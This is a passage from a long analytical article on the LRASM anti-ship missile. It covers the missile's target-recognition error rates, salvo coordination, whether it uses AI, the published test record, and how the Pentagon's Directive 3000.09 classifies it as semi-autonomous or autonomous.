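| Medium | 95% | 1% | 4.9% | 42.5% |
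| High | 80% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5.4% |

The medium threshold looks reasonable when the cue is fresh, but an old cue requires the high threshold to keep the risk about the same. At the high threshold, the missile fails to recognise its target one time in five, so jamming that prevents an update can make an attack fail even if the missile never hits a wrong ship.

Even if another ship would produce a false match, the missile may find its target first. Suppose the missile examines the ships in random order and attacks the first one that passes the medium threshold. With 55 other ships, it hits the target about 73 per cent of the time, hits a wrong ship 24 per cent of the time, and finds no match in the remaining 3 per cent. With 5 other ships, it hits a wrong one 2.6 per cent of the time. A missile that examined every ship before attacking the best match would probably do better, but a longer search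 uses more fuel and gives the defenders more time to react.

The result is worse if the target has left the area or already sunk. Every match is then false, so a missile that attacks any match has the full 42.5 per cent chance of attacking the wrong ship.

The calculation treats the errors as independent, so wrongly matching one ship doesn't change the chance of wrongly matching the next. In practice, a poor library entry or fog could affect many ships together. For the same average error rate, linked errors make a false match less likely on any one mission, but when one occurs, several ships may match at once.

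It also gives every ship the same 1 per cent chance of a false match, although a frigate similar in design to the target is far easier to mistake for it than a fishing boat is. Suppose instead that 50 of the 55 ships are merchant vessels with a 0.01 per cent chance each, and 5 are similar warships with a 10 per cent chance each. The chance of at least one false match is 41.2 per cent, almost the same as before, but nearly all of it comes from the 5 warships. If recognition software reliably rejects merchant ships, enlarging the search area raises the risk most when it adds warships similar to the target.

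### Silent ships, crowds, weather and decoys

A ship can avoid giving itself away to LRASM by radar if it keeps its radars off and relies on warnings from others. The missile's infrared seeker may still find the ship, but only at shorter range, and in a large search area the missile might never come close enough. IBTimes UK therefore overstates the dilemma when it calls it nearly impossible for a ship to defend itself against LRASM, on the grounds that the radar a ship needs to see the missile also reveals the ship.

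Many ships transmitting at once create a different problem, because their signals overlap and the software has to sort out which pulses came from which ship before it can match any of them. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a review finding that automatic target recognition works reliably in good weather against an uncluttered background, and that false detections rise significantly when either condition is missing. They were writing about military recognition systems in general, and the LRASM's may do better than most. Some loss of reliability in bad weather is still hard to avoid, since fog, rain and low cloud all weaken an infrared picture. IBTimes UK says that the missile can find ships even in bad weather because it does not use radar. That may hold for the radio-frequency sensor, but it can't be assumed for the infrared seeker.

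Decoys are designed to imitate the features the software measures. One that transmits like a warship may attract a missile that relies on radio signals, and a strong source of heat may divert an infrared seeker. Using both sensors makes the missile harder to fool because a decoy has to match the ship's signals, heat and shape in the same place. Even an imperfect decoy may cause the missile to miss the real target if the confusion lowers that target's score below the threshold.

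The library can be wrong or out of date. A refit can change a ship's outline or its radars, and a navy may reserve some radar settings for wartime so that nobody can record them beforehand. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a general shortage of data for developing recognition software, because developers need examples of the target in many kinds of weather and against many backgrounds, and governments often keep such collections secret. The software they surveyed cannot learn a new target's features after launch. If a new enemy frigate is not in the library, the missile will either fail to recognize it or misidentify it.

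A missile that correctly identifies a warship could still endanger a ferry beside it, and better recognition does not solve this problem. Military & Aerospace Electronics says that LRASM's software avoids neutral shipping in crowded areas, and Kongsberg puts the chance of its own missile inadvertently attacking a civilian ship at close to zero, but both claims concern mistaken identity. Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that existing recognition software ignores whatever does not match a target, so it cannot judge whether civilians or civilian objects surround the target. The software also cannot recognise that the target has surrendered.

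### Several missiles in one attack

Navies fire anti-ship missiles in salvos, several at a time, so that some get through the defences. DOT&E says that LRASM can operate alone or in a salvo, but missiles in a salvo do not have to communicate with each other. Planners can give each missile a different ship, route or arrival time before launch. The division of targets is then a human decision, and it remains in place if the enemy jams the datalink.

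Live coordination would require the missiles to exchange information in flight. Boulanin and Verbruggen distinguish simple sharing, in which systems pass on what they detect but work towards separate goals, from collaboration, in which software coordinates their actions towards a common goal. They found only basic sharing in deployed military systems in general, but they also report that Brimstone missiles in a salvo can coordinate to reduce the chance of several hitting the same target when that would be a waste, or to strike in a set order.

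Press accounts credit LRASM with something similar. Military & Aerospace Electronics says the datalink feeds the missiles a live electronic picture of the battlefield, so that several can share data and coordinate an attack "in a swarm". The Debrief, an online news site, also says the missiles share data during flight, and that a four-missile test in 2024 was "likely" meant to try out these swarm abilities.

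Official accounts of that test give this reading little support. DOT&E records that the Navy fired a salvo of four missiles at a moving maritime target in March 2024, but does not mention the missiles exchanging data. Because there was only one target, the test could not have shown missiles dividing several ships among themselves, though it could have tested how they time their arrival. Lockheed Martin called the test "a graduation exercise" for the latest configuration. The War Zone (TWZ) reported in *Four Stealthy AGM-158C Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles Flew Together In Historic Test* that the Navy, citing operational security, refused to say whether the missiles approached from different directions. LRASM may well be able to coordinate attacks, but the public evidence for this comes from press descriptions, not from a reported demonstration.

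Coordination between missiles could reduce recognition errors or spread them. In the example with 55 other ships, if four missiles searched independently, an average of about one would go to a wrong ship. If they compared what they detected from different angles, they might correct the error. But if one missile passed a wrong identification to the rest and they used it, all four could attack the same wrong ship.

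### Does LRASM use artificial intelligence?

Press reports often say that the missile uses artificial intelligence. IBTimes UK describes a missile that finds and destroys ships with "onboard AI", Military & Aerospace Electronics says that AI software combines the sensor data, and The Debrief says that AI unifies the sensors. Three descriptions from organisations that buy and build the missile don't mention AI. NAVAIR refers to "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms", BAE Systems' product page *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) RF Sensor* refers to "semi-autonomous guidance", and BAE's 2013 announcement credits "signal processing algorithms".

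The term also appears in *Anti-ship Cruise Missile Tracks Target's Radar Using Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which is on the website of DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, but is labelled "External Non-Government". The text repeats the opening of the IBTimes UK article, which was relaying Popular Mechanics, so the claim in all three places comes from one magazine's description.

Press and official accounts also differ on the $48.1 million order for C-3 engineering work. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in its headline that the Navy was asking Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence to double the missile's range. In its notice of the order, the U.S. Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, describes work after a design review and the building of test missiles, but does not mention AI. The magazine names no source for its claim about machine learning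 in the C-3.

People disagree about whether LRASM uses artificial intelligence partly because the term has no fixed definition. Some would apply it to any software that recognises a ship. By that standard LRASM uses AI, but so do many older weapons, since Boulanin and Verbruggen date automatic target recognition to the 1970s. It is more useful to ask whether LRASM uses machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote. Engineers find it harder to predict how learned software will respond to something unlike its examples, such as a ship with an unfamiliar outline.

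There is little public evidence on whether the LRASM uses machine learning. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that the use of machine learning for target recognition had not gone beyond experimental research, and the first LRASMs entered service at the end of 2018, so the original software probably used conventional methods. This is weaker evidence about the current missile, because machine learning has advanced a great deal since then and the missile's software has changed. According to Naval Today, BAE Systems claims that the sensor software upgrade it announced in 2026 brought "improved capabilities", but does not name them. The upgrade may have added library entries, improved the sorting of signals or introduced machine learning, and outsiders cannot tell which.

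The companies' silence does not show whether LRASM uses AI. A manufacturer might be expected to advertise AI if its product had it, but it might also avoid the term because the details are secret or because autonomous weapons are controversial. The most defensible description is that LRASM uses automatic target recognition by methods that its makers have not disclosed. Knowing whether it uses AI would not settle whether it is autonomous, since Harpoon's simple radar seeker, which most people would not call AI, could home on a ship that nobody had chosen.

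### Error rates and what happens without a match

Neither the Navy nor the manufacturers have published how often LRASM recognises the right ship, how often it accepts a wrong one, or how these rates change in crowded water or bad weather. The Navy itself had trouble estimating the sensor's performance during development. DOT&E said in its 2017 and fiscal 2018 reports that difficulty modelling the radio-frequency sensor put the Navy's simulations at risk, and that further details were classified. If the Navy cannot simulate the sensor well, it has to rely more on live flights, which can cover only a few combinations of ships, signals and weather.

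The public record also does not show what the missile does when no ship reaches the threshold. It could search until its fuel runs out and then crash into the sea, or it could destroy itself earlier. It could also lower its threshold and attack the closest match, or switch to another type of ship if the crew had loaded one as a second choice. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, some loitering munitions switch to secondary targets, and most of those that cannot return to base destroy themselves if they find no suitable target. A missile that ends its search without attacking protects other shipping but wastes a weapon worth several million dollars, while one that attacks the closest match may hit something more often, including ships that its crew never intended to attack.

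## What the tests have shown

Published tests leave little doubt that LRASM can fly to a stretch of sea, find a ship there and hit it. They provide almost no evidence on whether it would bypass the wrong ships to reach the right one, because the organisations that ran the tests never mention a ship that the missile had to avoid hitting.

### The three prototype flights

The first prototype flew on 27 August 2013 at the Point Mugu Sea Test Range, off southern California. According to DARPA, a B-1 bomber released the missile, which followed a planned route for about half the distance and then switched to autonomous guidance. It detected a moving, unmanned ship 260 feet (79 m) long and hit it at the intended point with an inert warhead. A Navy fighter followed the missile. DARPA designed the flight mainly to test the missile's flight and sensors, and says the hit went beyond those primary objectives.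 DARPA does not mention any datalink updates, so probably nobody steered the missile before it switched from its stored route to its own sensors.

A B-1B from the same squadron launched the second prototype in November 2013. According to Lockheed Martin officials in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Demonstration of new anti-ship missile nears end with $175 million contract* (2014), the missile received new targeting information over its datalink as it flew through its waypoints. It then switched to autonomous guidance, identified the target with its sensors, descended, "verified" the target and hit it. Air & Space Forces Magazine, reporting the company's announcement, adds that the bomber sent the updates and that the target represented a moving ship. Neither account gives the number of ships on the range or the point at which the missile switched to autonomous guidance.

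The updates made the second test easier by shrinking the area the missile had to search. The word "verified" suggests that the missile checked the ship's identity at close range, but if only one ship was there, the test didn't show whether the missile could reject the wrong ship.

In the third flight, on 4 February 2015, which again used a B-1B at Point Mugu, the missile avoided an obstacle. Defense One, working from DARPA's announcement, calls the test successful but does not say whether the missile hit a target, how many ships there were, or when the missile began to guide itself. "Successful" may mean only that the missile avoided the obstacle.

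### One ship or three in August 2013

StrategyPage's *A True Autonomous Hunter-Killer Missile* (2013), a commentary published nine days after DARPA's release, describes the first flight differently. In its account, three unmanned, destroyer-sized ships were moving around the test area. The missile flew several hundred kilometres by GPS, began a search pattern, detected electronic or visual signs of one of the ships and hit it.

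StrategyPage cites no source for these details. DARPA mentions one target and no search pattern, and its 260-foot ship was about half as long as a modern American destroyer. DARPA's account is more reliable because it ran the test, though its short press release could have left out other ships that were present. The number of ships matters because a newspaper's account of a 2013 flight later became part of the dispute over whether the missile chose its target.

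Even if StrategyPage is right, the flight did not test whether LRASM can tell ships apart. In its account, all three ships were targets, so the missile could not have hit the wrong one. Testing this ability would require including a ship the missile was supposed to avoid.

DARPA's plans after the two 2013 flights suggest that this part of the work was unfinished. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the agency intended to pay Lockheed Martin $175 million for two more years of development, including sensor software for attacking "specific high-priority targets in densely spaced groups of surface ships" and improvements to the infrared seeker to demonstrate that it worked in poor visibility. Developers often keep improving something that already works, so these plans don't prove that the prototypes lacked the ability, but neither the hits nor the company's description of them shows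 that the prototypes had it.

### DOT&E's findings on the first version

DOT&E has reported on LRASM every year since fiscal 2017. Its first eight annual reports record the following firings.

| Fiscal year | Version and aircraft | Missiles fired | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.0, B-1B | 1 | Engaged a moving target ship |
| 2018 | 1.0, B-1B | 8 (four single shots, two pairs) | Engaged the moving target ship "with limitations" |
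| 2019 | 1.0, F/A-18F | 4 (two single shots, one pair) | "Partially successful", with two hardware failures |
| 2020 | 1.0, aircraft not given | 1, in Exercise Valiant Shield | None given |
| 2021 | None | None reported | Too little data for a preliminary assessment |
| 2022 | 1.1, F/A-18E/F | 3 | None given |
| 2023 | 1.1, aircraft not given | Not given (one test event) | None given |
| 2024 | 1.1, F/A-18F | 5 (one salvo of four, one single shot) | Can hit the target in "benign conditions" |

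These figures do not give a hit rate. In its fiscal 2018 report, DOT&E lists the successful B-1B tests as numbers 1, 2/4, 3, 5 and 6B. The list includes the 2017 shot and does not match the six flights of 2018 one for one. The label 6B suggests there was also a 6A, but DOT&E does not mention it. DOT&E also does not explain the "limitations", which could concern the test conditions or the missile's behaviour.

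In fiscal 2019 DOT&E counted two hardware failures and wrote that the programme had addressed them. A year later, reviewing all the tests from 2017 to 2019, it reported "multiple hardware and software failures" that the Navy was still addressing. The longer period may explain the larger number. The type of software failure matters more here than the frequency, because an error in engine control might cause the loss of a missile, whereas an error in ship recognition might send it to another ship. The public reports do not distinguish between these types.

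DOT&E was blunter about the test conditions, writing in 2019 that the flights had not taken place "in realistic operational environments" and in 2020 that the whole assessment had "limited operational realism". The tests were part of a Quick Reaction Assessment, a shortened evaluation that lets a service field an urgently needed weapon before its full operational test. Both the Air Force and the Navy already had LRASM in service when DOT&E made the 2020 remark.

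DOT&E delivered its fuller conclusions on version 1.0 in classified reports in September 2018 and early 2020. Officials with access to them may know much more about how well the missile tells ships apart. Outsiders therefore cannot infer from the lack of a public verdict whether LRASM passed or failed.

### Version 1.1 entered service before its main test

In 2020 DOT&E recommended a full operational test of the improved version, LRASM 1.1, that would stress the missile under "the full set of expected operational conditions". The public report does not list those conditions. For a missile meant to attack a defended warship in a denied environment, they ought to include jamming, decoys and other ships near the target. The recognition software also deserved particular attention, since DOT&E wrote in fiscal 2021 that the targeting algorithms were likely to affect the missile's performance more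 than anything else.

The Navy again began with shortened testing. DOT&E reports that the Navy fired three missiles with inert warheads at unmanned, moving targets off Point Mugu in August and September 2022, as part of another Quick Reaction Assessment. The full operational test was due in fiscal 2023, but hardware production delays postponed it. According to DOT&E, the Navy decided in early 2023 to field the missile anyway. Version 1.1 entered service that November, and the operational test began in July 2024, before DOT&E had approved a plan for it.

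Descriptions of the four-missile salvo of March 2024 differ sharply in tone. EurAsian Times' *US Tests ‘Most Lethal’ AGM-158C-3 Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile* relays Lockheed Martin's statement that the test demonstrated "inherent high-end lethality" and the Navy's statement that it met every mission objective. DOT&E concluded only that LRASM 1.1 can hit its target under the benign conditions of the test. Both accounts may be right, because the objectives may have been modest. EurAsian Times also calls the missiles C-3s, but DOT&E identifies them as version 1.1 and expected no C-3 firings before fiscal 2026.

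In July 2024 the Navy fired a single missile at a maritime target, mainly to measure how much damage the missile does to a ship. Problems with the test instruments prevented the Navy from collecting the data it needed, and DOT&E asked it to repeat the test with the C-3. Balestrieri, writing for the commentary site 19FortyFive, says the missile was fired in a 2024 sinking exercise, in which forces fire live weapons at a retired ship. This may be the same shot, but DOT&E does not name an exercise.

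At the end of fiscal 2024, DOT&E still had too little data to judge whether LRASM 1.1 was operationally effective, meaning able to do its job in real combat. It planned to give its assessment in a classified report the following year. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that LRASM was still under the office's oversight in September 2025. In June 2026 The Aviationist, citing DOT&E, described the operational test as still under way, though it may have relied on an older report. If the test was still unfinished, the Navy had by then kept version 1.1 in service for two and a half years without completing its main test.

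### Simulation and sensor flights

Each live shot uses up an expensive missile, so the Navy plans to get much of the missing realism from simulation. A simulation can add jamming, decoys and any number of ships at little extra cost. But the Navy needs live results to check the simulation against. In 2022 it had too few live flights to accredit its simulation, or formally accept it as good enough for an evaluation. The Navy left the simulation out of the Quick Reaction Assessment for version 1.1.

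More flights of the same kind would only partly solve this. If a model correctly predicts how LRASM hits a lone ship in clear weather with no jamming, there is good reason to trust it in those conditions, but not when a similar frigate is two miles from the target and a jammer is running, because no flight has checked that part of the model. DOT&E had a related concern in fiscal 2024, when it asked for more realistic threats in future live tests to provide better data for checking the simulation. By then the simulated tests were more realistic than the live ones, but the Navy had still not finished accrediting the simulation.

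The developers also collected real data more cheaply by flying LRASM's sensors on a jet and a helicopter. DOT&E reports that by the end of fiscal 2017 the Navy had made 54 test runs with the missile's two sensors and control unit mounted in a Sabreliner, a small business jet. The Navy had earlier tried the infrared seeker on a helicopter, and it used a Sabreliner again for version 1.1 from March 2021 to January 2022.

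Flights like these are a much better test than firings of whether the software can tell ships apart. An aircraft can carry the sensors past tankers, ferries and friendly warships all day without endangering anyone, while engineers record which ships the software would have accepted as the target. DOT&E does not report which ships the Sabreliner flew past or how often the software identified them correctly. The Navy may therefore have useful unpublished evidence of how well the software distinguishes between ships.

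### The B-2 shot at the former USS Juneau

The only LRASM firing publicly reported in 2026 appears to be the one on 27 June in Exercise Valiant Shield. According to the Department of War's *Sinking Exercise Demonstrates Capabilities of Joint Force* (2026), a B-2 launched one LRASM in an attack by aircraft, surface ships and submarines on the decommissioned Juneau, more than 200 nautical miles off Guam. Breaking Defense's *US flexes new ship sinking weapons at summer naval exercises* (2026) presents the firing as a display of long-range attack by stealth bombers.

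The department does not report whether the missile hit. The Juneau's sinking does not show that it did, because several other weapons struck the ship. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Air Force Discloses B-2 Can Launch Stealth Anti-Ship Missiles In Surprise Announcement*, write that a torpedo from a Japanese submarine appears to have finally sunk it. The clearest new fact was that the B-2 can use LRASM, which the Pentagon had never before publicly acknowledged (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

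The conditions were nearly the opposite of a denied environment. The organisers knew which ship they meant to sink and roughly where it was, and an E-2D, a carrier-based radar aircraft, took off to support the exercise. The organisers had also surveyed the site to keep other vessels safe. This was a necessary precaution with live weapons, but without other vessels nearby, the exercise could not show whether the missile can tell its target from other ships.

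A hulk also normally has no working radar for LRASM's radio-frequency sensor to detect and no running engines to stand out in the infrared. Organisers can fit a hulk with transmitters and heaters, but the official account does not mention any. Without them, the missile would have had to rely on an accurate cue and the shape of the hull. A hit would then show that LRASM can attack a silent ship whose position is well known, but it would be little evidence that the missile can recognise an enemy destroyer by its radars.

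The year's other published test work concerned the aircraft rather than LRASM's ability to find ships. Naval Today's *US Navy moves forward with F-35C LRASM testing* (2026) explains that the flights completed in April checked how the F-35C behaves with such a heavy load under its wings. The testers used JASSM test missiles as well as LRASMs. JASSM could stand in for LRASM only because the testers were not examining the ship-finding sensors, which JASSM lacks.

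### What it would take to test discrimination

A hit on a lone ship shows that navigation, the seeker and the final steering worked on that flight, but not that the missile recognised the ship. The old Harpoon would produce the same result, as would any missile that attacked the first large object it found.

DARPA, Lockheed Martin and DOT&E's reports for fiscal 2017 to 2024 describe no firing in which testers jammed GPS or the datalink, and none with a similar warship, a merchant ship or a neutral vessel near the target. The only account of other ships nearby is StrategyPage's, in which all three ships were fair targets. Secret tests may have included bystanders, but the public cannot use those tests as evidence.

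The small number of firings is also a problem. Even if all 13 missiles in the 2017 to 2019 tests had hit, which DOT&E does not claim, there would be some doubt about how reliable the missile is against a lone ship in easy conditions. A missile that hits 80 per cent of the time would still hit 13 times in a row about one time in eighteen.

Wrong matches are harder to measure because they should be rare. If a missile flies past ten other ships and ignores them all, that sounds reassuring, but a missile with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly matching each ship would pass the same test 60 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake from a missile with a 1 per cent error rate, testers would need about 300 encounters with other ships:

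1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

With ten other ships on the range each time, that means 30 firings. At the Pentagon's 2019 average of $3.8 million each, the missiles alone would cost about $114 million. The testing would probably take more than 30 firings, because ten ships seen on one flight are not ten independent tests, and enough of the ships would have to be warships similar to the target.

The Navy could not reasonably do all of this with live shots. It could use sensor flights to estimate how often the software accepts the wrong ship, then fire a few missiles to check that the complete weapon behaves as expected from those flights. For the firings, it could put an inert warhead on each missile and place three unmanned hulls on the range, one fitted to resemble the target, one a similar warship and one a merchant ship. It could give each missile an hour-old cue and jam the datalink after launch.

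The most informative version of the test would leave out the chosen target but include a similar warship. If the missile flew on until it ran out of fuel, that would be good evidence that it was searching for the ship its crew had chosen. If it hit the similar warship, the test would show that the missile will sometimes attack a ship no human selected when nobody can abort the attack.

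## How the Pentagon's directive classifies the missile

LRASM's official label comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The department issued it on 21 November 2012, nine months before the first prototype flew. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), it was the first policy on fully autonomous weapons that any country had announced. The directive applies to LRASM whether the missile is semi-autonomous or autonomous, because it covers guided munitions that can "independently select and discriminate targets".

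### The 2012 definitions

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive's original text, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention" after a person activates it, even if that person can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected.

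Both definitions depend on the word "select", which has a narrower meaning in the directive than in everyday speech. Target selection means deciding that one target, or one specific group of targets, "is to be engaged". A crew can make that decision before launch, from a report, about a ship it will never see. A missile that then examines eleven ships and attacks one of them has selected it in the everyday sense, but under the directive, finding the ship is a separate task. In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, prioritize selected targets, time the attack and steer the weapon on its final approach. People have to keep control only of the decision about which targets or groups to attack.

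Most of what LRASM does near the target can therefore count as semi-autonomous. Without a radio link, it can search a stretch of sea, compare ships with its library, reject some and home in on another. It still qualifies if a person chose that ship beforehand.

However, the directive defines autonomous weapons by their capabilities and semi-autonomous weapons by their intended use. A missile whose software allows it to attack any warship, but which the Navy intends to use only against chosen ships, therefore seems to meet both definitions, and the 2012 text has no rule for deciding between them.

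Because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on intention, LRASM would still be semi-autonomous if it misidentified a ferry as its target and hit it. The department would class the attack as an "unintended engagement", its term for damage to people or objects that operators did not mean to target.

### Missiles that lock on after launch

The 2012 text also lists homing munitions that lock on after launch, which resemble LRASM, as a type of semi-autonomous weapon. Their seekers first detect the target during flight. These munitions qualify if they rely on tactics and procedures to maximize the likelihood that the seeker's "acquisition basket" contains only targets a person selected. The acquisition basket is the area in which the seeker can pick up a target when it switches on.

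A crew can keep other ships out of the basket by waiting for a fresh cue, choosing a route that avoids a shipping lane or setting the seeker to switch on late. Under this passage, even a Harpoon can be semi-autonomous. Its radar has little ability to tell ships apart, but it does not need to if there is only one ship in the basket. The text sets no minimum probability, so it does not establish how many other ships would be too many.

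LRASM does not fit this passage well. Its designers wanted it to work with an old cue and no link, when tactics do least to keep other ships out of its view. In the earlier example, an hour-old cue in busy waters left about 55 other ships in the search area. The missile would have to rely on recognition software to avoid hitting them, whereas the Harpoon crew relies on careful timing.

That does not make LRASM autonomous, because the passage gives an example of a semi-autonomous weapon, not a test that every such weapon must pass. The general definition still covers a missile sent after a target that a person chose. But anyone who cites the passage to defend the semi-autonomous label would have to show that LRASM crews can usually keep other ships out of the seeker's acquisition basket.

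### What depends on the label

Under the 2012 rules, an autonomous weapon needed approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Semi-autonomous weapons were exempt and went through the ordinary purchasing process.

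The directive also exempted two groups of autonomous weapons from senior review. The first was human-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets. The second was systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment. A missile for sinking warships belongs to neither group, so an autonomous LRASM would have needed the review.

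Before development, the three officials had to check, among other things, that the design allowed for human judgement, that there was a plan for realistic testing and that lawyers had completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they had to ensure that testing had assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to defeat it. This check might have been difficult for LRASM. DOT&E wrote in 2019, when the missile was already in service on the B-1B, that the flight tests had not taken place in realistic operational environments.

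Classifying the missile as autonomous might not have delayed it for long, though. The deputy secretary of defense could waive all of the senior review except the legal part in cases of "urgent military operational need", and LRASM began with an urgent request from Pacific Command.

The Department of Defense required testing and legal review for all weapons under the directive, including semi-autonomous ones. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the requirement that three senior officials, from outside the service that wants the weapon, confirm that the testing and review are good enough.

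### Two common misreadings

The directive permits autonomous weapons, although people sometimes describe it as a ban. It sets out a process for approving them and instructs commanders to use autonomous systems in line with their approval. Within a week of the directive's release, Mark Gubrud, a critic writing for a group that wanted a ban, wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) that the policy appeared to presume that the United States would develop, deploy and use such weapons. Robert Work, who was deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, supported these weapons but read the policy in a similar way. He wrote in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that it leaves the department free to pursue fully autonomous weapons.

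The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a crew can exercise all of that judgement before launch. It is another misreading to say that a human must supervise every attack. Work points out that the directive doesn't require a person to be what specialists call "in the loop", where the weapon waits for the person's approval before it continues, or "on the loop", where the person watches and can stop it. He gives the example of a bomb that releases 40 small self-guiding warheads seconds before they strike, which would need 40 operators if a person had to supervise each one. A supervision rule would also defeat the purpose of LRASM, since nobody can supervise a missile whose link an enemy has jammed.

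Official statements help sustain this misreading. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, a Pentagon official promises that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may be true if the critical decision is the launch, but the directive contains no such rule. The same report describes a revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, according to which future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

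### Four possible launch orders

Suppose a patrol aircraft has found a flotilla of six enemy warships, including two destroyers of the same class. A crew preparing to fire LRASM might program it to attack one specific destroyer, either destroyer, any ship in the flotilla, or any enemy warship it finds in the area.

The order to attack one particular destroyer is the easiest to classify. A person has selected an individual target, so the missile is semi-autonomous however long it has to search. Carrying out the order is harder. LRASM can probably recognise a ship's class, but there is no good public evidence that it can tell two sister ships apart. If it hit the target's sister ship by mistake, the department could call that an unintended engagement. But if the designers knew that the software could not distinguish the two, it would be hard to maintain that they intended the missile to engage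 only the ship the crew had named, since the order would in practice be to attack either.

When the crew orders an attack on any ship of this class in the flotilla, it picks the two destroyers and explicitly leaves the missile to select which one to hit. The 2012 text allows a person to select "specific target groups" but does not define the phrase. On Work's reading, once a person approves an attack on a specific group, the weapon can destroy any target in it and still be semi-autonomous. He acknowledges that some people disagree because the operator never selected the particular target that the weapon hits. The wording favours Work, since the directive would have no reason to mention groups if a person had to choose every ship individually.

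The same reasoning covers an order to attack any ship in the flotilla. The missile could also rank the six ships and attack the most valuable, because the 2012 text lists "prioritizing selected targets" among the tasks software may perform. So even if LRASM locates the most powerful enemy ships by itself, as Δημητράτος claims, that would not be enough to make it autonomous under the directive. The classification would also depend on whether the crew had first selected the group.

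The group's membership is less clear by the time the missile arrives. A seventh warship may have joined the flotilla after launch, or a tanker may have come alongside to refuel it. The crew never selected either ship, but software looking for a cluster of ships near the expected position might count both as members. The 2012 text does not specify whether a group means the ships the crew knew about or whatever ships fit the description later.

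Work's reading is also hard to apply when the cue is old. He classes as autonomous weapons that search a set area for "imprecisely located groups or classes of targets". A flotilla last seen an hour ago is a specific group but imprecisely located, so one could use Work's paper to justify either label. His reading works best when the crew knows roughly where the group is, but LRASM's designers could not count on that.

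A crew that orders the missile to attack any enemy warship in an area has chosen a kind of target and a place, but no particular ships. Read naturally, the 2012 text makes the missile autonomous in this case, because no person has determined that a particular ship or group is to be engaged. But the text did not define "specific," so an official could have argued that all the enemy warships inside a marked area were a group that a person had selected.

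The missile might behave the same way under the group order and the area order. It could, for example, hit a lone enemy frigate that is inside the search area but 30 miles from the flotilla and unconnected with it. That hit would be an error if the order was to attack the flotilla, because nobody selected that ship, but a success if the order was to attack any enemy warship in the area.

### What changed in 2023

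The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) replaced the 2012 version in January 2023. Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the original, reviewed the changes clause by clause in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) and found the core definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons unchanged in substance. The new text replaced "human operator" with "operator", but as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, it defines an operator as a person.

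The most important addition for LRASM is a definition of "specific target group", which means a discrete group of potential targets, such as "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels". A general class of targets, or a specific type such as one model of tank, does not count. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the reissue because the old phrase had caused "considerable confusion".

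The definition almost explicitly classifies an order to attack any ship in a known flotilla as semi-autonomous. An order to attack any enemy warship in an area is autonomous, because "enemy warship" is a general category. An order to attack any destroyer of one class is semi-autonomous only if it is limited to a particular flotilla. Without that limit, the crew has selected a type of ship rather than a specific group.

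| Launch order | 2012 text | 2023 text | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| This one ship | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Whether the label holds if the software cannot tell the ship from its sister |
| Any ship of this class in this group | Semi-autonomous on Work's reading | Semi-autonomous | Whether a ship that joins later belongs to the group |
| Any ship in this group | Semi-autonomous on Work's reading | Semi-autonomous | The same, with more kinds of ship at risk |
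| Any enemy warship in this area | Probably autonomous | Autonomous | Little |

The 2023 text also changed the rule for weapons with more than one mode of operation. Under the 2012 text, the exemption from senior review depended on how the department intended to use a weapon, and commanders needed approval before using it differently. Since 2023, semi-autonomous weapons have been exempt only if they come "without any modes of operation in which they are intended to function" as autonomous ones. If LRASM had a setting for attacking any warship in an area, it would now need senior review even if crews nearly always specified a single ship. Adding such a setting to the C-3 through new software would also require senior review. An upgrade that only improved recognition would not, though the department would still have to test it.

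The 2012 rules required designers to make weapons complete an attack within the time that commanders and operators intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. In 2023, the Department of Defense also added a limit on geographic area. An LRASM cut off from its operators can't ask for instructions, so if it fails to find its target within those limits, it should end the attack. This is the closest there is to an official answer on what the missile does when no ship matches. But these are requirements for designers, and no published test shows that LRASM meets them.

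The 2012 directive had a rule on lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on, or integrated with, unmanned platforms. A weapon that lost its link must not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The rule seems to fit LRASM, but it probably never applied to the missile, which flies from crewed aircraft. Work's quotation omits the reference to unmanned platforms and so presents the rule as covering all semi-autonomous weapons. The rule does not appear in the corresponding 2023 paragraph as Scharre reproduces it. Whether it applies makes little difference for LRASM, because a missile designed to pick new targets after losing contact would fail the main definition of a semi-autonomous weapon anyway.

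Some of the 2023 additions also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. If LRASM uses artificial intelligence, testers must confirm that its algorithms can be quickly reprogrammed with new data, which would be useful because the missile's library may not include an enemy's newest ships. The department also explained that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking. This definition allows for the trade-off in setting a match threshold, but the text gives no figure for an acceptable level.

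Senior review changed only slightly. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs took over the chairman's role in it, and different under secretaries now share the approvals before development and before fielding. Any one of the approving officials can request an urgent-need waiver, whereas the old text named all three together.

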